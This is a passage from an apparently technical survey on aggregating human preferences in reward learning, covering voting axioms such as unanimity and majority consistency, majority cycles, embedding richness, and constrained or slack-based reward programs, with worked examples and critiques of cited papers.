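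They doubt that failing the majority axiom is a fault. When $p$ rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the fitted direction turns by about 2 degrees, while the axiom requires a sudden turn of 90 degrees. That turn would reverse the ranking in half of all possible comparisons because 2% of the votes changed. If the two voters are principles, say helpfulness and harmlessness, the axiom would make the reward ignore harmlessness whenever helpfulness had 51% of the weight, which few developers who wrote down both principles would want.

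Averaging instead gives a minority a share of the decisions. The two voters disagree on half of all directions. With 25% of the votes, the smaller group wins on about 20% of those directions, and with 49% it wins on about 49%. Hollender and Kraiczy point to similar arguments about combining rankings. In *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, Lederer, Peters and Was (2024) propose a rule that picks the ranking with the smallest sum of squared distances to the voters' rankings. They argue that it suits cases where the result should reflect groups in proportion to their size, and they find in experiments that it behaves similarly to a mean.

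The objection is strongest when the population consists of two blocs. If many annotators' vectors are spread evenly over a narrow arc in two dimensions, the axiom selects the middle one, and the result moves only slightly when a few annotators change their minds. A developer may also prefer majority rule for some questions, such as whether to comply with a particular request, where letting each side decide a share of similar requests would look arbitrary. So the jump is a good reason not to require majority consistency of every reward model, but it doesn't show that averaging is always fairer.

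Hollender and Kraiczy's abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference was more optimistic about data. It presented uniform coverage as a way to recover the "axiomatic guarantees" in the limit, without mentioning equal lengths. Its result on larger models covered only polynomials. In a later paper, Nasipuri and colleagues report the polynomial result and note that majority consistency still fails with uniform directions. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted loss that enforces both unanimity and majority consistency. The current version of Hollender and Kraiczy's paper contains no such result.

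### What balanced data would require

A developer can equalise the lengths of the difference vectors with a line of code, but balancing their directions is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest scaling the vectors to length 1 and applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. If a few directions dominate, the developer can give the others more weight or collect more comparisons along them.

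Equal variance in every direction is only a partial check, though. Suppose half the comparisons differ only in firmness, half differ only in explanation, and all have length 1. Principal component analysis would find no imbalance. Suppose also that three quarters of the voters have the vector $(1,2)$ and the rest have $(-1,-1)$. Voters then split three to one on both kinds of comparison, so the fitted weights are about (1.1, 1.1). For a new pair whose difference is $(-3,2)$, all the voters prefer the second answer, but the model scores it 1.1 lower. This reversal is much larger than those in the earlier examples. It occurs because no comparison involved a trade-off between the two features, so nothing in the data indicated that the majority cares twice as much about explanation as about firmness.

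Unanimity is also harder to guarantee in high dimensions. With three principles as voters, the weights that satisfy unanimity in every direction are sums of three vectors, so they lie in a three-dimensional part of the space. Embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and fitting to any finite random sample of directions will almost certainly move the weights slightly out of those three. There is then some direction in which all three principles weakly favour one answer and the model favours the other. More data make such reversals smaller and confine them to pairs on which every principle is nearly indifferent, but no finite amount removes them all. A realistic guarantee would have to ignore preferences below some margin or tolerate a small share of failures. Hollender and Kraiczy leave for future work the question of how many comparisons would be enough.

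The theorem also assumes that every voter judges every direction. This is feasible for written principles, because a language model can judge the same pair of answers by each principle in turn. Human annotators usually judge different pairs, so balancing the directions can give some annotators more influence than others. Suppose 18 annotators make five comparisons each about length, and two others make five each about medical caution. Giving the two subjects equal weight makes each comparison about medical caution count nine times as much as one about length, so each of those two annotators has nine times the influence of each of the other 18. The developer may have good reasons for weighting the data this way, but doing so also decides how much each annotator's judgments count.

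Even when every voter covers every direction, whether that coverage is uniform depends on the embedding. If the developer doubles the scale of the explanation coordinate, the same answers have different difference vectors, and a uniform distribution over the new directions isn't uniform over the old ones. In the firmness example, the weight on firmness relative to explanation rises from 0.53 to 0.63. Both rewards satisfy unanimity because they are sums of the voters' vectors with no negative coefficients, but the second gives the majority more influence, although nobody's opinion or vote changed. Unanimity limits the developer to a range of compromises, and the scale of the embedding helps determine which one training produces.

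Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding space has any meaningful reference measure for judging whether data is balanced, and when a guarantee should instead follow the comparisons that matter in the application. Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework takes the second approach. It separates the distribution of training comparisons, over both people and queries, from the distribution of queries after release, and it states each person's weight in the welfare total explicitly. Its guarantee for pooled training holds only when the two distributions of queries match. A developer who reweights comparisons towards a uniform sphere loses that match unless users' queries are also uniform. The reweighting protects unanimous preferences on every question, including many that no one will ask, but it can lose the protection that matching gives to people's average results on the questions they do ask.

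## Richer representations and the appearance of majority cycles

Hollender and Kraiczy take the embedding as given and study how training treats the responses in it. But the embedding also determines which responses the reward model can score differently. If a network represents a reply that recommends gold and one that recommends silver by the same vector, both get the same score, and the reward model treats them as a single alternative. Dong and colleagues argue that a richer embedding can therefore represent people's preferences in more detail, but that the extra detail can reveal majority cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce.

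### Three answers in a cycle

Their example has the same vote shares as Ana, Ben and Carla's cycle, so the three necklace answers can stand in for the example's abstract ones. Two thirds of people prefer L (the long list of factors) to S (the short reply that it depends), two thirds prefer S to G (the reply that picks gold), and two thirds prefer G to L. Two yes-or-no features describe each answer: whether it gives concrete advice and whether it is short. L has only the first feature, S has only the second, and G has both.

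Suppose the embedding records only whether an answer gives advice. L and G then have the same embedding, so the model predicts an even split between them, although G wins two thirds of the votes. The model also can't distinguish S's contest with L from S's contest with G. S loses to L by two to one and beats G by two to one, which averages out to a tie. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score, and the cycle doesn't appear in the data as the model represents it.

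An embedding with both features separates all three answers. To match the votes, L would have to lead S by $\ln 2$, S would have to lead G by $\ln 2$, and G would have to lead L by $\ln 2$. These leads add up to $3\ln 2\approx2.08$, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero:

$$\big(r(L)-r(S)\big)+\big(r(S)-r(G)\big)+\big(r(G)-r(L)\big)=0.$$

No scores can fit all three comparisons, and the best fit is again a three-way tie. Adding the second feature changed why the predictions are wrong, but not the predictions themselves.

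### Embedding loss and agreement cost

Dong and colleagues turn this distinction into an exact formula. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the loss of a model that predicts every vote share correctly. Let $\tilde P_\phi(y\succ y')$ be the average vote share over all pairs of responses to the prompt that the embedding $\phi$ can't distinguish from $y$ and $y'$. For any reward $r$ that depends on a response only through its embedding,

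$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^*=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_x(y\succ y')\,\|\,\tilde P_\phi(y\succ y')\big)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde P_\phi(y\succ y')\,\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ compares a yes-or-no outcome of probability $p$ with one of probability $q$, and the averages are over prompts and independently drawn pairs of responses. The embedding loss is the information that $\phi$ discards by merging responses. The agreement cost is the remaining gap between the averaged vote shares and the model's predictions. The two add up exactly because the model makes the same prediction for all pairs that $\phi$ merges, so only their average vote share affects how well that prediction does.

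In the necklace example, with each answer drawn equally often, the figures are:

| Embedding records | Distinct alternatives | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 2 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Advice and length | 3 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Agreement cost can arise without a majority cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. The ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, but scores that match the first two percentages would predict that 69% prefer A to C. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that, in general, scores can match the vote shares exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared responses. A majority cycle violates this condition, but so do many sets of votes with no cycle.

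Agreement cost can also come from shared parameters. In the earlier example, 60% preferred the direct answer at prompt P, everyone preferred the cautious one at prompt Q, and the model had one parameter for both. The embedding distinguished the two answers at each prompt, so the embedding loss is zero. The whole excess loss, about 0.042 on the same basis as the table, therefore counts as agreement cost, even though two answers can't form a cycle. This happens because the formula averages vote shares within each prompt, while the function that turns embeddings into scores is the same for all prompts. A linear reward that reverses a unanimous preference also adds to the agreement cost. Agreement cost includes everything the scores fail to fit after the embedding merges answers, and only part of that involves conflicting majorities.

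### What the lower bound implies

To connect agreement cost with cycles, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound. Let $\phi_d$ be an embedding with $d$ dimensions and $e_d$ the average squared difference between the true and averaged vote shares. For any margin $\delta$ between 0 and one half, the excess loss is at least

$$2e_d+\frac12\Big(\ln\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}\Big)^2 C_d(\delta).$$

Here $C_d(\delta)$ is a weighted probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$, judged by the averaged vote shares. The weight is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ among the three pairs, so cycles with a lopsided majority count for less. (The paper describes the weight as discounting near-even pairs, but $p(1-p)$ is largest at an even split.)

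For the two parts to move in opposite directions, the embeddings must be nested, meaning that each one keeps every distinction the previous one made. This holds if $\phi_d$ consists of the first $d$ coordinates of a fixed embedding, but generally not when a developer replaces a base model with a larger one. With nested embeddings, $e_d$ never rises as $d$ grows. Dong and colleagues prove a weaker claim about cycles, that $C_d(\delta)$ stays above a lower bound that never falls, and they note that $C_d(\delta)$ itself may fall.

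Merging responses can create a majority cycle in a population that agrees on how to rank them, and it can hide a cycle in a population that is divided. Suppose nine answers are numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and everyone agrees on this order. An embedding that merges them into the groups {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7} creates a cycle. A random answer from the first group beats a random answer from the second in five cases out of nine, and the second group beats the third and the third beats the first at the same rate. A richer embedding that separates all nine answers removes the cycle.

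The bound also applies only to scores whose predictions are no more lopsided than the averaged vote shares. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but ordinary training can violate it. In the earlier example, where 60% ranked three necklace answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A, the fitted scores predicted that 78% would prefer A to C, when only 60% did. A cruder bound holds without this condition, because in any cycle the scores must tie or reverse at least one of the three pairs, which puts the prediction for that pair off by at least $\delta$. The agreement cost is therefore at least $\tfrac23\delta^2$ times the unweighted probability of a cycle.

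The conclusion that an embedding can be too rich has a more serious problem. If a richer embedding keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, it allows every reward the coarser one does, because the reward can ignore the added distinctions. In the necklace example, a model whose embedding includes length can still give L and G the same score. The lowest attainable loss therefore never rises as distinctions are added. The lower bound can fall and then rise without the loss doing the same. In the necklace example with $\delta=1/6$, the bound drops from 0.037 to 0.012 when the second feature is added, while the best total stays at 0.038. It is still true that a richer embedding can't remove the misfit caused by a real cycle.

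The same decomposition applies to direct preference optimisation, with the policy's log-probabilities serving as the scores. The printed lower bound for that case has $8e$ in place of $2e$, but the necklace example is a counterexample. A policy identical to its starting model, with an embedding that merges all three answers, has an excess loss of 0.038, which is below the $8e$ value of 0.148.

### Training the embedding and the scores together

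Developers usually train the embedding along with the scores. The loss adds the two terms without favouring either. Both embeddings in the necklace example have the same total, so the loss does not distinguish between them.

Dong and colleagues also study several rounds of training, in each of which the developer fits an embedding and a reward, then shifts the distribution of responses towards high scores by multiplying the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescaling. The next round of comparisons comes from the new distribution. They show that the embedding error grows if the pairs that the embedding represents badly tend to score highly, and that the probability of drawing a cycle grows if the responses in cycles score highly. Fitting the reward does not control either correlation.

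For example, suppose the starting model gives six answers equally often. Three are good and form a majority cycle, and the other three are poor. The chance that three random draws contain the whole cycle is $6/216$, or about 3%. After training removes the poor answers, it is $6/27$, or about 22%. If the poor answers had formed the cycle, training would have removed it. Training can therefore concentrate a model's output on answers over which majorities conflict, even though such conflicts were rare among the answers the developer first collected.

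The process stops only when all the remaining answers to a prompt have the same score. Dong and colleagues call this degenerate because the reward no longer ranks anything, though a policy that always gives its single best answer also meets this condition. RLHF usually penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model, which would stop it earlier, but their update has no such penalty. The result is more relevant to developers who repeatedly collect comparisons on the latest model and train from there.

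### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues computed both terms on artificial data and on three datasets of human preferences: ratings of jokes from Jester, rankings of kinds of sushi, and judgments of chatbot dialogues from MT-Bench. The artificial annotators belonged to several types, whose utilities combined a shared ranking, a cyclic part that differed between types, and noise. In the artificial data, each item's embedding was the first $d$ digits of a random binary code, so the embeddings were nested. For the human data, the embeddings came from two small pretrained sentence encoders, MiniLM and MPNet, for the jokes and sushi, and from MiniLM alone for MT-Bench. At each embedding dimension, the researchers grouped items with the same embedding and fitted one score per group.

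As the dimension increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in every dataset. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, though the paper says only that this may be true for MT-Bench. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't state effect sizes or test whether the dips exceed chance.

The two opposing trends are weak evidence for the theory, because they mostly follow from the definitions. Embedding loss can't rise when embeddings are nested. Agreement cost is zero when the embedding merges everything, so it has to rise at some point in any dataset that scores can't fit exactly, with or without majority cycles.

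The dip in the total would be more informative, but it can't occur when the embeddings are nested and the scores are fully fitted. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since the estimates for the human datasets come from the full data. The fitting may have stopped early. The researchers used gradient descent with shrinking steps, and more groups mean more scores to fit, each with a smaller share of the gradient. For the direct preference optimisation curves, the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group. These curves therefore show the effect of that averaging, not what training would learn from a coarser or finer embedding.

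### How likely cycles are in theory

The downside of a rich embedding depends on how often real preferences contain cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, assuming no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no majority cycle. It also proves that if at least three annotators each draw a ranking of $n$ responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so a cycle becomes almost certain as $n$ grows. A bound of the same form holds when some responses are more popular than others, as long as their popularity weights stay within fixed limits.

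This result concerns a growing number of responses, although Dong and colleagues describe it as being about a growing pool of annotators. Adding annotators makes much less difference. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability that three responses form a cycle is $1/18$, or 5.6%, with three annotators and approaches 8.8% as the number of annotators grows. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues that drew the population's mix of rankings at random, about 6% of the mixes were cyclic.

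More responses make at least one majority cycle more likely. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, and with three annotators each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 43%, and with 300 responses it is over 99%. But the share of all groups of three that form a cycle stays at 5.6%. It is nearly certain from the theorem that scores will disagree with some majority, but the theorem gives little information about how many.

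A cycle may also leave the best answer unaffected. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them with a win rate between 51% and 53%. The fourth also has the highest average win rate, so standard training, which scores each response separately, still ranks it first.

Random rankings leave out much of the structure of real opinions. If annotators differ only in their preferred answer length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from that length, an odd number of annotators can never produce a majority cycle, however many answers there are. This is a classic result by the economist Duncan Black. Cycles require people to differ in more than one way. People often do, but the random model assumes that they differ in every way.

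### How common cycles are in data

Existing collections of rankings suggest that majority cycles are the exception. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) examined 354 sets of majority preferences without ties from PrefLib, a public library with data on subjects such as films, sushi and elections. Of these, 294 (83%) contained no cycle. The two largest sets had 240 and 242 alternatives, far fewer than the number of answers a language model can write to a prompt. Both contained cycles, as one would expect if cycles become more likely with more alternatives.

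There is less evidence about chatbot answers. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found a cyclic component in the log-odds that was larger than sampling noise could explain. No single score per model can therefore fit the votes exactly. This doesn't establish a majority cycle, because preferences become intransitive only when the cyclic part outweighs the part that scores can represent (*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, 2026). The votes also compare whole models over many prompts, so they don't show whether majority preferences form a cycle among the answers to any one prompt.

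Xing also shows that a cyclic component can arise when everyone has the same values. If a serious flaw in one answer is hard to notice, votes on that pair will be close to even, while an obvious but less important difference produces a lopsided vote. The log-odds then do not sum to zero around a loop. In one of Xing's examples, the majority is right about every pair, but the fitted scores still rank the second-best item first. More careful annotators would help in that case but would not affect a cycle caused by settled disagreement.

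Developers often use language models, rather than people, to label comparisons, so cycles in these models' choices also matter. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that a language model's repeated choices can form cycles when pooled, and explains these cycles as the result of mixing several coherent orderings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that, among 20 models, more capable ones had less frequent cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle frequency on questions from Quora. Excluding models that strongly favoured options in a particular position weakened the correlation to −0.60.

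Cycles may be more common when the voters are criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked a set of language models separately by performance metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, at least one set of three metrics produced a majority cycle among three models. This is a low threshold, since one cycle is enough for a subject to count. Still, a developer who treats three written principles as voters also has few voters, many alternatives and conflicting criteria.

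Measuring cycles among human annotators would require at least three answers to the same prompt and enough people judging each pair to establish the majority. Most preference datasets have only one pair per prompt or one annotator per pair. Sparse labels can also create false cycles, as in the earlier example where a different person judged each pair of necklace answers, so counting cycles in raw labels would overstate how often the population's majority preferences form cycles.

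The embedding probably doesn't hide cycles in current reward models. It has thousands of dimensions and gives almost any two different texts different vectors, so a larger model would have few merged responses left to separate. The misfit due to cycles then depends on the population and on which answers the policy writes. Developers who want to represent cycles can't rely on a single score for each response. Maximal lotteries don't use one, while *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) keeps the score and adds a cyclic component that depends on the pair.

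Even when majority preferences form a cycle, some set of scores respects every unanimous preference, because if each person's ranking is coherent, the preferences everyone shares can't form a cycle. Merging responses can rule out those scores, since merged responses tie even if everyone prefers the same one. A richer embedding can therefore only increase the number of unanimous preferences that scores could satisfy, but training must still choose scores that satisfy them.

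## Imposing voting axioms as constraints or as part of the loss

A developer who wants unanimity to hold can impose it as a constraint on the scores or add a penalty to the loss for every violation, rather than rely on the Bradley-Terry loss to select scores that respect it. An and Du list both options and a third, which is to train as usual and measure how often the axiom fails. They warn that a soft penalty can fail without anyone noticing.

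### Filling a ranking one position at a time

Ge and colleagues, who proved that a linear reward model can reverse a unanimous preference, also proposed a replacement for standard training in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, satisfies unanimity, but often no linear reward can produce its ranking. The new rule follows the Copeland ranking as far as linear rewards allow, working from the top:

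1. List every pair of responses on which all annotators agree. The final ranking must order these pairs the same way.
2. For first place, try the responses from the highest Copeland score to the lowest. Take the first one that some linear reward can put on top while respecting the list.
3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

Each trial is a linear program that checks whether some weights $\theta$ satisfy a set of inequalities of the form $r(a)\ge r(b)+1$. A computer can solve each program quickly, and $m$ responses require at most about $m^2$ of them.

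Take four answers to the necklace question. G recommends gold, V recommends silver, L is the long list of factors, and S is the short reply that it depends. Suppose the embedding places S in the middle of the other three:

| Answer | Embedding | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| S | (0, 0) | 3 |
| G | (1, 0) | 2 |
| L | (0, 1) | 1 |
| V | (−1, −1) | 0 |

These contests come from three annotators with the vectors $(1,-0.3)$, $(-0.3,1)$ and $(-0.3,-0.7)$. Their rankings are G > S > L > V, L > S > G > V and V > S > G > L, respectively. The three annotators don't all agree on the order of any pair, so the list in step 1 is empty.

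S is the first candidate for the top place because it wins all its contests by two to one. But S always scores zero, and the other three scores always add up to zero, so they can't all be below S. The rule puts G first instead. S can come second, and L and V follow. The weights $(1,-0.3)$ produce this ranking, which is identical to the first annotator's and puts the majority's favourite second.

Ge and colleagues used an instance with five annotators and nine responses to show that majority winners alone are not enough, and the list of unanimous pairs matters in that instance. The compromise has the highest Copeland score but can't come first, and two other responses tie for the next-highest score. On one set of ballots, all five annotators rank one of these two below the compromise. A rule that ignored unanimity could still put that response first through a tie-break, but the list excludes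 it from first place, so the other response comes first.

### What the rule guarantees and what it assumes

The rule satisfies unanimity by construction, so in the earlier counterexample with six necklace answers, it ranks $c'$ above $c$, as everyone wanted. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, because if a linear reward can produce the majority ranking, that ranking is the Copeland ranking and the rule returns it. Ge and colleagues also prove that a response comes first if more than half of the annotators rank it first, and that the winning response stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking.

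The rule lacks separability, which requires that if two groups of annotators separately produce the same ranking, their combined ballots produce it too. In an example with seven responses, two groups each produce a ranking with $a$ first and $b$ second, but the combined ballots put $b$ first. A developer who collected comparisons in two countries could find that the rule ranks one answer first in both countries but another first in the pooled data. Imposing one axiom can also make a rule violate another. The Kemeny rule satisfies separability when restricted to linear rankings but can violate unanimity, and forcing it to respect unanimity makes separability fail.

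All these guarantees assume that every annotator's ranking comes from some linear reward. Under that assumption, some linear reward always satisfies all the unanimous pairs, since any annotator's own vector does. If the assumption fails, the rule may have nothing to return. Suppose the embedding records only length, three answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2, and everyone likes the middle one best. A linear reward always ranks one of the two extremes first, but the unanimous pairs rule out both, so the rule can't put any answer in first place. Nasipuri and colleagues object that a developer can't test the assumption without collecting complete rankings. The assumption is also restrictive, since ten responses have about 3.6 million possible rankings and a linear reward with two features can produce at most 90 of them.

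The rule uses only the unanimous pairs and the majority winners, so annotators don't have to submit complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from a sample. Majorities are easier to estimate this way than unanimity, because a small sample can be unanimous by chance.

The rule also does not fully determine the weights. In the six-answer counterexample, any weights $\theta$ with $\theta_1>0$ and $\theta_2>\theta_1/2$ give the right ranking, including $(1,0.6)$. But $(1,0.6)$ reverses the unanimous preference on the earlier unjudged pair whose difference is $(-0.01,0.012)$. Weights of $(1,1)$ would order that pair correctly, but the rule does not favor them over $(1,0.6)$.

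### A correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the axioms and give up exact linearity. They add a correction, which they call slack, to the score of each response $c$:

$$r(c)=\langle\theta,\phi(c)\rangle+\varepsilon_c.$$

With large enough corrections any ranking is possible, as it is when every response has its own score. Their first program, called the slack program here, looks for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms:

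$$\min_{\theta,\varepsilon}\sum_c|\varepsilon_c|\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(a)-r(b)\ge\eta\ \text{ for all }(a,b)\in\mathcal{P},\qquad |\theta_j|\le1.$$

Here $\eta$ is a small margin, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the unanimous preferences and as many of the other majority preferences as the program can impose together. The limit on the weights fixes their scale. Without it, a developer could reach the margin by multiplying $\theta$ by a large number, which would make the total slack meaningless.

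In the example with four necklace answers and $\eta=0.1$, the solution is $\theta=(0.1,0)$, with a correction of 0.2 for S and none for the others. The scores are 0.2 for S, 0.1 for G, 0 for L and −0.1 for V. They give the majority ranking, which no linear reward could produce.

This is one linear program instead of up to $m^2$, and it always has a solution, whether or not the annotators' preferences are linear.

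When majority preferences form a cycle, Nasipuri and colleagues sort the responses by how many majority contests they lose, fewest first, and drop only the majority constraints that contradict this order. The program could also satisfy pairwise majority consistency by dropping every majority constraint, but then a cycle among three mediocre responses would remove the constraints favoring a response that beats every other. With the sorted order, that response loses no contest, so it comes first and keeps all its constraints. The method also keeps unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, every response that beats $y$ also beats $y'$, and $y'$ loses to $y$ as well, so $y'$ loses more contests and comes later in the order.

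When there are no majority ties, this order is the Copeland ranking. If three responses form a majority cycle, each loses once, so an arbitrary tie-break determines which majority preferences the program drops. The program then imposes the remaining ones with the full margin $\eta$, whereas standard training with separate scores leaves the three responses tied.

The total slack is at most $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$ for $m$ responses, because with $\theta=0$, corrections that space the scores $\eta$ apart, centred on zero, add up to this amount. Some instances need at least half this bound. The proof uses embeddings so close together that no permitted $\theta$ can separate any two responses by more than $\eta/2$, so the corrections have to supply the rest.

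According to the paper, the total stays below a constant if $\eta$ is at most about $1/m^2$. This gives limited reassurance, because the bound shrinks with $\eta$ even when the linear part contributes nothing. Zero slack is more informative because it shows that a linear reward meets every constraint in $\mathcal{P}$ on its own. Positive slack doesn't prove that no linear reward can meet them all, because $\eta$ may exceed the largest margin such a reward can reach.

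### Responses without a correction

Only responses in the dataset have a correction. A new response gets only the linear score $\langle\theta,\phi(c)\rangle$, and the guarantee doesn't extend to it. In the necklace example, suppose the language model writes a paraphrase of S with nearly the same embedding. The original scores 0.2 and beats G, while the paraphrase scores about 0 and loses to G, although two of the three annotators would presumably prefer it. If the developer drops the corrections, the original S also loses to G and ties with L.

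Nasipuri and colleagues acknowledge that only $\theta$ is practical to deploy when there are far more responses than features. The weights that need the least slack are not necessarily the best weights to use without it. In their example, one annotator ranks four responses that have a single feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The annotator's order, from best to worst, is −1, −2, 60, −3. The slack program produces a slightly negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs. A positive weight would reverse only two, but it would score the response at 60 so high that correcting its rank would take a lot of slack.

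Their second program, called the penalty program here, therefore also charges the linear part for its own mistakes:

$$\min_{\theta,\varepsilon}\sum_c|\varepsilon_c|+\lambda\sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal{P}}\max\big(0,\;\eta-\langle\theta,\phi(a)-\phi(b)\rangle\big),$$

with the same constraints as before. In the example with one feature, $\lambda=30$ is enough to make the weight positive, and the total slack rises from 3.03 to 4.95. Ideally, the penalty would count the reversed pairs. The researchers prove that with such a count, raising $\lambda$ never increases the number of violations, but minimising a count takes too long on large problems. The penalty program adds up the shortfalls in margin instead, and in their tests violations fell as $\lambda$ rose, though not perfectly steadily.

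The new term is the standard hinge loss applied to majority labels. Neither program uses the size of a majority, so a five-to-nothing vote imposes the same constraint as a three-to-two vote. The linear part is therefore a linear rule that depends only on which response wins each majority contest, and Ge and colleagues proved that every such rule reverses a unanimous preference on some set of ballots. Their result concerns responses that annotators judged, so dropping the corrections can break the axiom even without new responses. The linear part cannot break the axiom this way when some permitted $\theta$ meets every constraint with the full margin $\eta$, because the optimal slack and penalty are then both zero.

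### Results on the deliberation ballots

Nasipuri and colleagues compared both programs with the linear Bradley-Terry reward on the ballots from their earlier measurement of reversals, in which groups of five people ranked four statements. The ballots come from experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements for people who disagree, and the full collection covers 2,710 groups. For each sample of 500 questions, the researchers counted the preferences in $\mathcal{P}$ that each linear reward reversed, leaving out the corrections:

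| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack program | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Penalty program | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

The share of reversals drops from 17.51% to 1.39% between the last two rows, a reduction of about 92%. The 16.12% reduction reported in the paper is the difference in percentage points.

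The researchers counted reversals on the same ballots they had used to fit the rewards, and they describe no held-out questions. This matters because the model has 768 weights, while four statements on each of 500 questions give only 1,500 independent score differences. The paper also shows that if the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features, and the embeddings have no special alignment, some linear reward fits any ballots whose majorities form no cycle. With 100 questions and all 768 features, the linear reward could therefore satisfy every constraint even if people had filled in their ballots at random.

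The researchers also reduced the embeddings to fewer dimensions, which makes the fit harder. These are the results for 500 questions:

| Dimensions | All reversed, penalty program | All reversed, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous reversed, penalty program | Unanimous reversed, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 250 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
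| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The large advantage appears only when the model has enough weights to fit nearly every ballot. At 150 dimensions the advantage is about two percentage points, and at every reduced dimension in the table the penalty program reverses more unanimous preferences than ordinary training does. This is probably because the program counts all majorities equally. When the model can't fit every pair, the program will reverse a unanimous preference if doing so preserves two narrow majorities. The Bradley-Terry loss gives a five-to-zero vote more influence than a three-to-two vote. A heavier penalty on unanimous pairs might correct the problem, but the paper doesn't test one.

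The slack depends on the number of dimensions in the same way. With $\theta=0$, a strict ranking of four statements needs a total correction of $4\eta$, so at the paper's margin of $10^{-5}$ the 500 questions would need at most 0.02 in total. The slack program used about 0.002 at 768 dimensions, a tenth of that, and about 0.013 at 150 dimensions, where the rankings depended more on the corrections than on $\theta$.

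The Bradley-Terry baseline was also at some disadvantage. The researchers limited its weights to between −1 and 1 and stopped the optimisation after at most 100 iterations, so the loss may not have reached its minimum. Hollender and Kraiczy's example with one voter showed that a limit on the weights can itself cause reversals. Minimising the loss also fits the model to vote shares, whereas the test counts only majority winners.

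On artificial ballots with 11 voters, 50 responses and 25 features, the penalty program again had the fewest reversals. Its advantage over Bradley-Terry grew as the voters' rankings became more scattered.

### Networks trained as voting rules

Another group of researchers trains a neural network to act as the voting rule. The network receives a complete profile and outputs one or more winners. Researchers can run it on any number of new profiles to measure how often an axiom holds outside the training data.

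In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) compared three architectures. The multi-layer perceptron takes the profile as one long list of numbers, and the convolutional network takes it as an image with one column per voter. The third turns each voter's ranking into a vector, averages the vectors, and passes the average to a small perceptron. Reordering the voters doesn't change the average, so this network satisfies anonymity by design.

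Hornischer and Terzopoulou first trained their networks on profiles labelled with the winners under plurality (which counts first places only), the Borda count or the Copeland rule. The networks imitated the rules well but often broke axioms that the rules always satisfy. The averaging network matched the plurality winners on about 95% of new profiles, yet it satisfied neutrality on only about 80%. Neutrality requires that if the alternatives are renamed, the winners change names in the same way. They note that the neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test because the network has to be consistent across 50 renamings of each profile. Adding renamed copies of profiles to the training data didn't reliably improve neutrality more than adding the same number of new profiles.

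Hornischer and Terzopoulou also describe an earlier experiment by Burka and colleagues (2022) that trained a perceptron on plurality winners in elections with seven voters and three alternatives. The perceptron matched the plurality winner 86% of the time and the Borda winner 95% of the time. An and Du suggest that common ways of encoding ballots, together with the training process, push networks towards the Borda count. The theorem relating Bradley-Terry scores to the Borda count, by contrast, holds at the exact minimum of the loss regardless of the network's tendencies.

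In their last experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou removed the example winners and trained on the axioms alone. For a profile $\mathbf{P}$, the network gives each alternative $b$ an output $f(\mathbf{P})_b$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a probability of winning. The loss for unanimity is

$$L_{\text{unanimity}}(\mathbf{P})=\sum_{(a,b):\ \text{everyone prefers }a\text{ to }b}\sigma\big(f(\mathbf{P})_b\big),$$

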